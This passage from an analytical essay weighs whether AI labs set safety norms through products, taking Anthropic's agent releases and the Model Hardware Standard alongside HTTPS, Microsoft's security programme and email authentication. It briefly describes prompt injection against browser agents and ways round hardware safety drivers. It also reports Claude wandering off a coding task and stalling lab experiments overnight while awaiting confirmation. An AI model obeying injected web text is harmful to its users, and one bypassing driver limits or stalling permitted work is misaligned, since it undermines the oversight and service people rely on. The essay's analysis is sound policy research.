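In October 2024, a month before MCP, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. The model looks at screenshots, counts the pixels to the spot where the cursor should go, then clicks or types. To invite Maria to lunch, it would open the calendar and fill in the form as a person would. This makes consent harder to arrange than in MCP, because the software receives a click at a point on the screen rather than a labelled request to send an invitation.

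In *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic gave a safety reason for the timing of the release. It had assessed the model at level 2 and judged that computer use mainly helped it apply skills it already had. Future models at level 3 or 4 might become more dangerous if they could also operate computers, so Anthropic thought it "likely better" to introduce the ability now and start dealing with its problems "before the stakes are too high". The model was still weak, scoring 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks on which people usually score 70–75%, although the next-best model of its kind scored only 7.7%.

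This reasoning holds if a weak model has the same problems as a strong one and the developer has time to learn from them. Prompt injection meets the first condition, since Anthropic identified it as a risk in 2024 and still had no complete defence in 2026. But the early start gave Anthropic only about seven months to learn. Five months after the release, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company's models were approaching level 3, and in May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections.

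Most of the lessons in Anthropic's announcement came from before the launch. While staff were recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic's safety teams identified prompt injection as a concern through their own analysis. The company had kept the model off the internet during training. With a US election weeks away, it also added systems to detect misuse and to steer Claude away from posting on social media or using government websites. But it released the feature as a public beta and left developers to take precautions against injected instructions.

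Anthropic's later account to NIST weakens the case for releasing an agent to discover threats. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that the threats it described, including prompt injection, came from its own security research and staged attacks "rather than observed incidents". It had therefore found the most serious known problem without a public release. The public beta may still have taught it how people use such an agent and where the agent makes mistakes, which a lab can't easily learn from its own staff.

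### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic was more cautious with Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act on websites. In August 2025 it gave the extension to about 1,000 subscribers to Max, its most expensive plan for individuals. Anthropic told NIST that the open web is unusually hostile to agents and that it wanted its most experienced users to try the extension first. It used what it learned from them to build safeguards before offering the extension to all paying users. In March 2026 it still called the product a research preview.

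A trial with only a thousand users limits the damage if something goes wrong, and it can show a company that its agent misreads forms or asks for approval too often. But so few users are a poor target for criminals, who according to Anthropic still make more money from phishing and ransomware. Experienced users are also more likely than most people to notice an agent misbehaving. A smooth trial is therefore weak evidence that the product will resist attack once millions of people have it.

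Anthropic did not tell NIST what it had learned from the trial or which safeguards had resulted, so rivals could use that account to copy the staging but not the findings.

OpenAI and Perplexity were already staging their releases before Claude in Chrome, so Anthropic's trial can't have inspired them. OpenAI launched Operator, its browser agent, in January 2025 for US subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, and Perplexity first offered its Comet browser to its highest-paying subscribers that July. Starting with the most expensive plan is also an ordinary way to ration computing power and reward good customers, and companies would probably do it even if they had no concern for safety.

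The safeguards in these products vary widely. Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying, and works inside a virtual computer with limited network access. Five of the 30 agents in the study offer a "watch mode" that lets the user follow critical actions as they happen. Comet carried on without approval once given a task, and the researchers found no documented sandbox for it. In 2025 security researchers showed that text on a malicious web page could act as a command to Comet.

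OpenAI also introduced a protection that no other agent in the Index had. ChatGPT Agent attaches a digital signature to each web request, so a website can verify where the request came from. Companies can learn from one another by releasing agents, but sometimes the safety-focused lab will be the one learning. If Anthropic adopted similar signatures, for example, it would be following OpenAI.

### The Model Hardware Standard

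Anthropic's latest attempt to set norms is the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification that lets agents operate equipment such as microscopes, robotic arms and liquid handlers (machines that move measured amounts of fluid). Anthropic opened a research preview of it on 27 August 2026. Alek Kemeny of Anthropic told TNW, "What MCP did for software, MHS will do for the hardware world" (*Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*). *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that MHS works with other companies' models as well as Claude.

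The standard relies on a driver, which is software that translates between a computer and a device. An agent sends the driver simple commands to read or change a value, such as a temperature. The device's owner can describe its quirks and dangers in ordinary language, for example how much a robotic arm weighs. The driver turns these notes into a reference file that lists what the agent can measure, what it can adjust and, in Anthropic's words, "what safety limits will be enforced".

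MHS differs from MCP's consent rules mainly in enforcement. Only the host can enforce MCP's rules, whereas an MHS driver sits between the agent and the machine and can refuse requests itself. If the limit on a heater is 60 degrees and an agent asks for 95, the driver can refuse, whichever company made the agent. Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, from an Amazon-backed project that is adding support for the standard, explains that devices declare their limits, emergency stops and interlocks (which block an action until it is safe). Agents then work within these constraints by default.

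An early test was encouraging, though small. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University deliberately created six faults, including a missing sample plate, a plate turned the wrong way, an active emergency stop and an unreachable instrument. The system blocked all six before any device moved. The unreachable instrument couldn't have moved anyway, but blocking the run also kept the other machines from starting.

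It is still uncertain how firmly the limits hold in general. As of 29 August, noze found no public specification, no written security model and no standard set of tests that a driver must pass. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) points out that Anthropic's announcement gives no details on authentication, permissions, audit logs or protection of the driver. Someone who could alter the driver could presumably alter the limits too. An agent with broad access to the lab's computer might also bypass the driver by using the manufacturer's own software. A driver also can't enforce limits that nobody has specified.

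The limits also don't ensure consent. A driver can check whether a temperature is within a set limit, but not whether a scientist agreed to the experiment. At the quantum computing company QuEra, Claude often stopped to wait for confirmation before steps it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments sat idle all night. QuEra preferred this to a reckless agent. But the pauses came from Claude's behavior, and a different model connected to the same laser might not pause. The safety limits are therefore easier to enforce than MCP's consent rules, but the agent and the company that built it still seem to determine who must approve an action.

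European law may add a stronger enforcement point. TNW reports that the EU's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, and that a manufacturer's own declaration will no longer be enough for high-risk categories. A file that limits the speed of a robotic arm might count as such a function. If it does, an outside body would have to assess it, whereas an MCP host needs no such assessment.

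### The trade between guidance and products

Guidance hardly increases the use of agents, so even a small improvement in safety is a net gain. Under premise 5, a product that led to 20% more agent actions would have to cut the average harm per action by about 17% to keep total harm from rising. MHS could well increase use in laboratories by more than 20%. Anthropic says MHS cuts the work of connecting equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Many developers already use Claude Code with individual devices, so agents were reaching this equipment anyway, but probably more slowly.

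One objection to guidance is that it binds nobody, not even its author since the 2026 rewrite. Its defenders can answer that guidance doesn't have to bind anyone by itself. At Seoul, governments turned an idea that companies could ignore into a promise with a deadline, and it helped that a company had already shown what such a policy could look like. Products haven't been more binding so far, as MCP's consent rules show. The August 2025 framework lacks a demand that a government or large customer could adopt and check, such as a safety report for every agent.

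Products bring in revenue, but they also invite competition. In its first Risk Report, in early 2026, Anthropic listed proof that AI can make money among the ways it might speed up other labs. OpenAI released Operator three months after Anthropic released computer use. Three months is surely too short to build such an agent from nothing, so Anthropic's release may have affected when OpenAI released Operator more than whether it decided to build it. The short gap is some evidence that computer-using agents would have come without Anthropic's release, but not that they would have come as quickly.

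The better argument for releasing products is that people can't write good rules for something nobody has used. At the biotechnology company Genentech, bubbles in a protein sample caused errors, and Claude kept retrying in the same well of the plate, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The researchers told it to move to a clean well and mix less, then wrote the lesson into instructions that later runs could reuse. Probably nobody would have thought to put that lesson in a framework beforehand.

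But Genentech learned this in a restricted trial, before Anthropic had released the standard to everyone. The argument from experience therefore supports testing agents with real users much more than it supports a wide release. It also depends on publishing the lessons so that other companies can adopt them. The hardware preview is a better model than the two earlier releases because access is limited, partners have described what went wrong, and Anthropic has promised to publish its findings when it makes the standard open source.

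## How browser makers made encrypted web traffic the default

Agent protocols are too new to show whether a safety rule can reach nearly everyone, but the web has been around long enough to show this. HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, sends them as plain text, so anyone on the network between a reader and a website can read or alter them. HTTPS encrypts the connection, detects tampering, and uses a digital certificate to confirm that the browser has reached the right site.

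Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect payments and passwords. *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, reports that 55–70% of page loads still used plain HTTP in 2015. Browsers and web servers had long supported HTTPS, but *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, by Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, points out that it was optional rather than the default. Each site's owner had to know about it, want it and set it up.

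Setting up encryption was a nuisance for site owners, who needed a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a web address. In 2015 the five largest authorities that sold certificates charged an average of $178 a year for a single site. Installing a certificate often took an administrator more than an hour, and owners let about a fifth of certificates lapse. Publishers also worried that an unencrypted advertisement on an encrypted page could set off a browser warning. Scott Helme, a security researcher, thought advertising was probably one of the biggest things keeping sites from switching to encryption.

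### Who held the levers

Google moved first by ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher in its search results, starting in August 2014. According to Google's *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014), the change affected fewer than 1% of searches, but the company might strengthen it after giving site owners time to switch.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Its founders came mostly from Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser), the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. It issues free certificates automatically. Software on a website's server proves that it controls the site's address, collects the certificate and later renews it. Certificates last only 90 days, which gives site owners a strong reason to automate renewal.

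Let's Encrypt also needed browsers to trust its certificates, so it arranged for IdenTrust, an established authority, to vouch for them, and they worked in nearly every browser from the start. DANE, an earlier scheme published in 2012, had no similar way to gain immediate browser support. Sites gained nothing from DANE until browsers supported it, and browser makers had no reason to support it until sites used it, so almost no sites or browser makers adopted it.

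Chrome and Firefox also began to reserve some features for encrypted pages, so sites that wanted those features had to adopt encryption. These included service workers, which let a site keep working offline. In April 2016, Chrome also stopped giving a user's location to unencrypted pages.

Browser makers then began warning users about unencrypted pages. *Moving towards a more secure web* (Schechter, 2016) announced that from January 2017 Chrome would label HTTP pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and that it would eventually label all HTTP pages. Firefox introduced a similar warning at about the same time. Chrome extended its label to every HTTP page in July 2018.

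In October 2025, *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome would go further the following October and ask for the user's permission before opening an unencrypted public site. The change shipped on schedule, and on 21 October 2026 *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that it was on by default for all users. Chrome asks on the first visit to a site, and asks again only if the user has stayed away for at least two weeks. It makes an exception for home routers and company intranets, which can't easily get certificates. Users can also turn the warning off (Oberoi, 2026, *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*).

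### How fast HTTPS spread

Google's *Transparency Report* has tracked HTTPS since early 2015, using data from Chrome users who share their usage statistics. The share of page loads over HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, and Thompson and colleagues say it has largely levelled off since. By November 2016, desktop users loaded more than half of their pages over HTTPS and spent two-thirds of their browsing time on HTTPS pages (Google, 2016). Adoption was slower on Android, where the share was 42% in late 2016 and 64% a year later, according to Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before*. By 2025, HTTPS carried 98% of page loads on Windows and more than 99% on Android and Mac, excluding routers and other private addresses.

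These percentages depend on how people browse. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, gives the example of two people who start from the same encrypted search page and read the same nine unencrypted results. HTTPS accounts for 10% of page loads for the person who opens each result in a new tab, and 50% for the person who returns to the search page between results.

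Measuring by page loads also gives most weight to a few giant sites, so Felt and colleagues counted sites as well. A site in the table below has HTTPS "by default" if it redirects visitors from HTTP to the encrypted version.

| Sites | Measure | In 2016 | February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 leading sites not owned by Google | HTTPS available | 39% (February) | 54% |
| 100 leading sites not owned by Google | HTTPS by default | 24% (February) | 44% |
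| About a million active sites | HTTPS available | 30% (April) | 40% |
| About a million active sites | HTTPS by default | 5% (April) | 10% |

Large sites moved much faster than small ones. By October 2017, 71 of the 100 leading sites used HTTPS by default. Felt and colleagues expected smaller sites to need five more years unless a new tool, hosting service or campaign produced a breakthrough.

### How much each measure contributed

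The measures overlapped, and none of these studies isolates the effect of any one of them, but the dates rule out some explanations. Chrome's HTTPS figures were already rising in 2014, before Let's Encrypt existed. More than half of desktop page loads used HTTPS before the first "not secure" label appeared, so the labels can't have caused that growth, although some site owners may have switched early because Google had announced its plan for them in September 2016.

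Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance in June 2013 came before all of these measures. Felt and colleagues write that many large sites switched after the public learned of surveillance and tampering. But Gmail had used HTTPS by default since January 2010, and the two groups behind Let's Encrypt joined forces in May 2013, a month before the disclosures. The news surely gave large companies a stronger motive, but it didn't lower the price of a certificate or shorten the hour of setup. In *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, Aertsen (2016) attributes the long delay in encrypting the web to technical complexity and poor economic incentives.

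The search ranking change was probably too weak to do much by itself, but it may have removed sites' fear that switching to HTTPS would hurt their ranking. In notes on a 2017 talk, Justia reports that the technology site CNET had worried that HTTPS would reduce its speed, search ranking and advertising income, and that all three improved after the switch.

Felt and colleagues attribute HTTPS adoption among the largest sites to public demand and the features that browsers reserved for HTTPS. They wrote in early 2017, too soon to assess the effect of the warnings. The warnings may well have contributed to the jump among leading sites later that year, but those sites were also responding to other influences.

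Let's Encrypt had the clearest effect, which was on small sites. By January 2019, about 35% of the HTTPS sites among the top million used its certificates, but those certificates protected only 3.6% of connections in a test version of Firefox. Let's Encrypt therefore helps explain the growth in HTTPS sites much more than the growth in encrypted traffic. Aas and colleagues, who built Let's Encrypt, report that most sites using it were new to HTTPS. Among sites that had stayed in the top million since 2015, however, three-quarters of those using Let's Encrypt had previously had a certificate from another issuer.

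Free certificates weren't always enough, because somebody still had to install them. In August 2017 Mirian and colleagues found HTTPS on 80.6% of the smaller sites that used Cloudflare, a delivery network that turned it on automatically for free. The share was 25.4% among smaller sites that ran their own servers and 23.8% at GoDaddy, which charged for HTTPS on several plans. These are correlations, and OVH, a French host that also turned HTTPS on automatically for new sites, reached only 49.2%. Still, they fit the pattern at Smithery, whose gateway handles logins for the MCP servers it hosts. Mirian's team calculated that if the 20 most popular hosts had moved all their customers to HTTPS, adoption among smaller sites would have risen to 69%.

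### Objections to the campaign

Pressuring every website to adopt HTTPS is hardest on the owners with the least money and skill. Let's Encrypt made certificates free, but that didn't help customers whose host charged extra for HTTPS or didn't support it. In the winter of 2017–18, Google's own Blogger service didn't offer HTTPS to people who used their own web address. Google fixed this by April 2018, shortly before Chrome began to label all HTTP pages as not secure. The order matters because a penalty is much easier to defend when the people it affects can already comply cheaply.

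A more lasting objection is that Google has the power to change the terms for every website, because it runs both a leading browser and a leading search engine. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives a recent example. Google intends Chrome to stop trusting one type of certificate authority key from 15 March 2027, as part of a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Visitors to any site whose certificate depends on such a key will then see a full-page warning. Site owners have just over three months from the announcement to replace their certificates.

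Defenders can answer that Google has mostly used this power for ends that others share. EFF called the 2014 ranking change "bold and welcome", Mozilla adopted similar warnings, and the US government required HTTPS on its own sites. But these examples show only that Google chose well, and it had a commercial reason to do so. Google sells advertising, and HTTPS stops internet providers from inserting their own advertisements into pages. A company with the same power but opposite interests could have blocked the norm just as effectively.

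The third complaint is that people ignore warnings, and Google's own staff agreed. Schechter cited research showing that users do not see a missing padlock as a warning and that they stop noticing warnings that appear too often. DeBlasio and colleagues add that the "not secure" label appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data. The label could still influence site owners, who don't want customers to see it, even if most visitors never noticed it.

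Chrome's new prompt relies on users to decide whether to open an insecure site, and Google waited to launch it until it would be rare. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that after the launch, nearly 95% of desktop users saw none in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. Agents can trigger far more prompts than that. The comparison suggests that makers of AI applications should first make risky calls uncommon, by limiting what an agent can do without extra permission, and then ask users about the few that remain.

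Encryption also doesn't make a site trustworthy. By some measures more than half of phishing sites now use HTTPS, and many have certificates from Let's Encrypt. Aas and colleagues reply that a certificate authority can't see what a site publishes from day to day and can only punish it by cutting off the whole site. They ask whether a major news site should lose its certificate because one advertisement contained malware. Their reply seems right, and Soria Parra made the same point about HTTP.

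### What this means for agent infrastructure

HTTPS spread once browser makers could penalise sites that didn't use it, and once Let's Encrypt and the hosting companies had made it nearly free to adopt. Neither condition seems to have been enough alone. StartCom, a certificate authority, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it didn't automate the work as Let's Encrypt later did, and most browsing stayed unencrypted. If Chrome had shown a prompt before every HTTP site in 2014, users would have seen it constantly and learned to click through.

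The penalty also depended on Chrome's ability to detect violations. A browser can detect whether a connection is encrypted, and an MCP host can detect whether a remote server requires a login, so Claude or ChatGPT could warn users about servers that don't, or refuse to connect to them. But a server can't detect whether a host shows a consent prompt, so it can't penalise hosts that never show one. The history of HTTPS is therefore encouraging for premise 4 on logins and tokens, but much less so on consent. Microsoft's Windows proxy suggests that an operating system comes closest to being a gatekeeper over hosts.

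Google's influence came from the number of people who used its products. This fits the Anthropic founders' belief that a lab needs commercial success to change what others do, but it doesn't show that the lab has to write the protocol. Netscape wrote a safer convention early, much as premise 3 requires, but for twenty years most web traffic didn't use it. Google had far more effect by enforcing a standard that another company had introduced.

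The case supports premise 2, but in a way that hurts the argument, because the early convention that lasted was the unencrypted default. It also gives a reason to doubt the need for hurry, since the industry eventually fixed that default. However, people's browsing stayed exposed for two decades before the fix, and an agent that deletes files or sends money could do more damage than an eavesdropper while people wait for one.

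Premise 5 was barely relevant here. The web was already enormous in 2014, and the campaign made existing traffic safer without adding much to it. Let's Encrypt could give away certificates without worrying that each one would put another person at risk, but a lab that gives away connectors for agents can't be sure of that.

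## Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing programme

Microsoft began its Trustworthy Computing programme in January 2002. It changed how it built its own software and then invited other companies to copy its methods. This is closer to Anthropic's idea of leading by example than Google's approach, which made the web safer by putting pressure on other people's sites.

### The worms of 2001

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, put the cost of the worm and its later strains at more than $2.6 billion. Code Red attacked Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's software for running websites. Another worm, Nimda, attacked IIS and other Microsoft products that September. Both exploited flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, but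 many customers had not installed the patches.

The two worms hurt Microsoft's reputation much more than its market share. The research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both to look for alternatives to IIS immediately. Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001) quotes the firm's complaint that IIS patches arrived "almost weekly". Bekker's *Netcraft on IIS* (2001) reports that 131,417 sites switched from IIS to a competitor in October, most of them to Apache, which was free. But IIS's share of all websites grew that month, to nearly 29%, and Baseline reports that it ended the year at 30.75%.

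### The memo

Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, spent 2001 helping product teams one at a time, and found that this didn't scale. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Howard recalls explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, the company's chairman, in a two-hour meeting that December. Howard also gave Gates a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, a new book by Howard and David LeBlanc.

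On 15 January 2002 Gates wrote to every full-time employee that when Microsoft had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the whole memo. Gates argued on commercial grounds that customers would not use .NET, Microsoft's new platform for internet services, unless they trusted it. Jack Clark made the same argument for Anthropic when he said that safer technology makes more money.

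Outsiders were wary. Schneier (2002), a security expert, couldn't tell whether the memo signalled a real change or was marketing. The Register mocked Gates's main example of good practice, a change to the Outlook email program, because Microsoft had made it only after years of public embarrassment. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the programme as the company's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed because it came from the company's top leadership.

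### The halt and the new process

According to Microsoft (2003), more than 11,000 engineers then stopped developing Windows for ten weeks of training, testing and code review, a total of over 2,000 person-years. Microsoft had usually turned a feature on by default if any customer might want it. In Windows Server 2003, the first operating system it released after the memo, it instead turned off or restricted more than 20 services, including IIS. Many customers hadn't known that IIS was running on their machines, so they had no reason to patch it.

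Microsoft turned the emergency review into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle, and formalised it in January 2004. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe six phases:

1. **Requirements.** The product team gets an adviser from a central security group and sets its security goals.
2. **Design.** The team lists the ways an outsider could reach the software, and switches off by default whatever most users won't need. It then works through each component, asking what an attacker might want, how they could get it and what would stop them. This is called threat modelling.
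3. **Implementation.** Programmers follow coding rules, scan their code for common mistakes, review it by hand and feed the software malformed input to see whether it breaks.
4. **Verification.** While customers try a test version, the team reviews the code again, including old code carried over from earlier products.
5. **Release.** Two to six months before the software is finished, the central group conducts a Final Security Review. If it finds a pattern of flaws, the team should return to the phase that let them through.
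6. **Support.** The team investigates flaws that people report after release, and uses them to improve its tools and training.

Microsoft's security staff considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the process. Howard told Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, that the process was mandatory for about 90% of the company's products by 2005. The central group enforced it, and its members did not work for the team they were reviewing. But as well as deciding whether a product passed, the final review gave senior managers a picture of the risks, so the process still depended on managers who were willing to delay a product.

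### Slammer, Blaster and the firewall

Two more worms struck in 2003. In January, Slammer spread through a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, that the company had patched six months earlier. In August, Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched less than a month earlier. That flaw was also present in Windows Server 2003, so Microsoft's engineers had missed it during their ten-week review.

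Better engineering also did not improve the software that people already had. In April 2003, MCPmag's *Viewpoint* pointed out that the vast majority of Windows computers ran versions from before the programme. It predicted that newer server versions would take several years to reach even half of the total.

In the month Slammer struck, Gates was still asking customers to protect themselves by installing patches, updating their antivirus software and using firewalls, according to Datamation's *Microsoft promises a more secure 2003*. Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, which could block unrequested incoming connections like those Blaster used, but it was off by default. In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a free update for XP that switched the firewall on without users having to know what a firewall was or approve the change.

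### Before and after

Microsoft measured its progress by counting security bulletins, the notices it publishes when it fixes flaws. The figures below are from a 2004 email by Gates, which Microsoft reproduced on an engineer's blog.

| Product | Period | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server, then Windows Server 2003 (serious flaws only) | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
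| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 15 months each | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 21 months each | 7 | 1 |

These are large drops, but bulletins are a poor measure of security. One bulletin can cover many flaws, and a Windows bulletin in April 2004 fixed 14. The rows for SQL Server and Exchange compare a product with its own later version, after researchers had presumably found many of the easier flaws, so some decline was likely anyway. Microsoft also decided how serious each flaw was, and it rated the Windows 2000 bulletins afterwards because it had no formal rating system when that product came out.

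The size of the drop also depends on who is counting and when. By March 2005 Naraine was reporting 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61% instead of 78%. In *Microsoft to Tweak Trustworthy*, Fisher (2003) cited nine bulletins for Windows Server 2003 as part of a mixed record, but a few months later Gates presented nine serious ones as progress. A count of flaws also doesn't measure harm, since Slammer exploited only one, which Microsoft had already patched.

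Lipner and Howard thought it too early for conclusive claims. Their best evidence is about IIS, the product that Code Red had attacked. Microsoft redesigned it for Windows Server 2003 and issued one bulletin for it in the next two years, about a component that was off by default. In 2022, James Forshaw, an independent researcher quoted in Microsoft's anniversary collection, said that exploitable bugs had become harder to find, but that there were more places to look for them.

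### Whether other companies followed

In 2003 Michael Stephenson, a product manager for Windows Server, said Microsoft hoped to share its methods "not only with our partners but also with our competitors". The company published *Writing Secure Code* for outside developers, released its Security Development Lifecycle in 2008, and later gave away some of its tools, including one for threat modelling.

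In 2007 Microsoft founded SAFECode, an industry group for sharing secure development practices, with EMC, Juniper Networks, SAP and Symantec. In 2011 an international standard on application security, ISO/IEC 27034, used Microsoft's lifecycle as a worked example. NIST lists both the lifecycle and SAFECode's guidance among the references for its Secure Software Development Framework. It updated the framework in 2022, after a presidential order on the security of software the government buys. As with Anthropic's scaling policy, a company wrote much of the early text and governments later added pressure to adopt it.

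Microsoft wasn't the only source, though. Datamation said that many organisations, including large ones, would find the lifecycle a poor fit, and named two lighter alternatives, one from the non-profit OWASP and one from the consultancy Cigital. A citation in a standard also doesn't show that programmers follow the practice. The lifecycle requires a central security group with the authority to question a release, and someone writing an MCP server alone has no such group.

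### The 2023 intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They had stolen a signing key that let them forge Microsoft's login tokens.

In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, describes a series of avoidable errors. The hackers used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. But Microsoft stopped replacing such keys by hand that year after a large outage, before it had finished building an automatic system. A separate flaw let a key for consumer accounts open business and government ones. The State Department discovered the intrusion using a log that Microsoft provided only with a more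 expensive licence. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It quoted Gates's memo at length and concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos". It also advised Microsoft to consider delaying new cloud features until security had improved, the choice Gates had promised to make 22 years earlier. Microsoft had once set an example for its industry, but it now lacked protections that other large cloud companies had, and Google had rebuilt its login systems after a wave of attacks in 2009.

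Microsoft's defenders could say that the lifecycle was designed for software that customers installed themselves, while the 2023 failures mostly concerned how Microsoft ran an online service. That explains why the lifecycle didn't catch them, but it doesn't excuse the company's priorities, because Gates had written that his principles applied to everything from operating systems to "global Web services".

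### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced a new programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the board was still investigating. After the board's report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote to staff that they should "Do security" if they faced a tradeoff between security and another priority. Unmitigated Risk reports that he also tied part of senior leaders' pay to security goals, which Gates's memo had not done.

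By April 2025 Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into its Secure Future Initiative (SFI), according to the company's *Securing our future* (2025). That is about fifteen times the labour of the 2002 Windows halt. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputes the company's claim that this was the largest such effort in history, because Microsoft didn't stop developing its main products this time.

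In its latest progress report, from July 2026, Microsoft said that phishing-resistant login covered 99.97% of the pairings of users and devices at the company (Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026)). It had also removed public access from more than 732,000 resources and shut down 1.4 million unused apps. Three of the initiative's objectives had reached their targets, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). Company leaders told Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, that the overhaul was working. These figures mostly measure how widely Microsoft has applied its protections, not how many attacks the protections stopped. They also come from Microsoft itself, and the public lost an independent body that could check them when the US government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety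 Review Board in January 2025.

### A norm that depends on one company

Nadella had to repeat Gates's instruction because a company's priorities last only as long as its managers keep choosing them. In 2002 the failures were public and customers were threatening to leave. Replacing old signing keys, by contrast, brought in no customers, and postponing it did no visible harm until someone stole one. The parts of the programme that lasted best didn't need managers to keep recommitting to them. Windows still switches its firewall on by default, and other organisations' standards still include practices from the lifecycle. Safety-focused labs can change their priorities too, as Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy shows.

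The case supports the argument for early agent infrastructure only indirectly, because Microsoft was a dominant company repairing products that people already used. Service Pack 2 could protect Microsoft's customers without rivals adopting anything, so it is not evidence for premise 4. The case does support premise 2, since Microsoft's permissive early defaults lasted for years and were expensive to replace. Premise 5 hardly applies to the 2002 halt, which delayed new features, whereas releasing MCP made agents easier to connect.

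Microsoft's change of attitude towards its customers' mistakes may be the most useful lesson for MCP. Steve Lipner, its director of security assurance, said in 2003 that misconfiguration caused 95% of security problems. He concluded that Windows was "entirely too difficult" to configure safely, and Microsoft changed the defaults instead of blaming its customers. Anthropic, by contrast, kept MCP's software kits unchanged in its dispute with OX Security and left the checking to developers.

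## Email, a protocol that succeeded without authentication

Microsoft could change the defaults in Windows because it owned Windows, but nobody owns email. Anyone can run a mail server, so a fix works only if a great many operators install it. The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which carries messages between mail servers, dates from 1982 and had no way to check who was sending a message. Engineers began to add checks in the early 2000s, but the largest mail providers didn't require the full set until 2024.

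### A protocol for a small network

Postel (1982), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, gave the protocol's objective as moving mail "reliably and efficiently". In Postel's example, Smith, who uses a machine called Alpha, writes to several people at a machine called Beta. The main steps are these:

| What Alpha sends | Beta's reply | What Beta has checked |
|---|---|---|
| `MAIL FROM:<Smith@Alpha.ARPA>` | OK | Nothing about who is sending |
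| `RCPT TO:<Jones@Beta.ARPA>` | OK | Jones has a mailbox |
| `RCPT TO:<Green@Beta.ARPA>` | No such user here | Green has no mailbox |
| `DATA`, then the message | OK | The message is complete |

Beta can refuse mail for Green because it can check its own mailboxes. It accepts Smith's address without checking it, and needs it mainly to return error messages. If someone on a third machine had typed Smith's address, Beta would have given the same replies. The "From" line that Jones sees is part of the message itself, so the sender can write anything there, including an address different from the one in the first step.

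This was a reasonable design in 1982. The network had only a few hundred machines, mostly at universities, government sites and their contractors, so an administrator could probably find whoever was causing trouble. Postel included optional commands for looking up a user's full name and listing everyone on a mailing list, which would help a spammer today. Mail also passed through relays between networks, so a genuine message from Smith might reach Beta from a machine other than Alpha. Alpha had no public directory where it could list the machines allowed to send its mail. The domain name system (DNS), where later fixes store their records, arrived in 1983.

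### What each repair checks

Suppose a criminal wants Maria to believe that her bank has emailed her. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), introduced in 2003, lets the bank publish a list of the machines that may send its mail. Maria's mail provider checks whether the connecting machine is on the list. But the provider chooses which domain's list to check from an address given in the first step of the exchange, which Maria never sees. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues stress in *From Matrix to Metrics* (2026) that SPF does not verify the visible "From" line. The criminal can give their own domain in the first step, pass the check, and still show Maria the bank's address.

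With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the bank's server digitally signs each message with a private key, and Maria's provider uses the bank's public key to confirm that nobody has altered the signed parts. But if a message arrives unsigned, the provider can't tell whether it is a forgery or the bank doesn't sign its mail.

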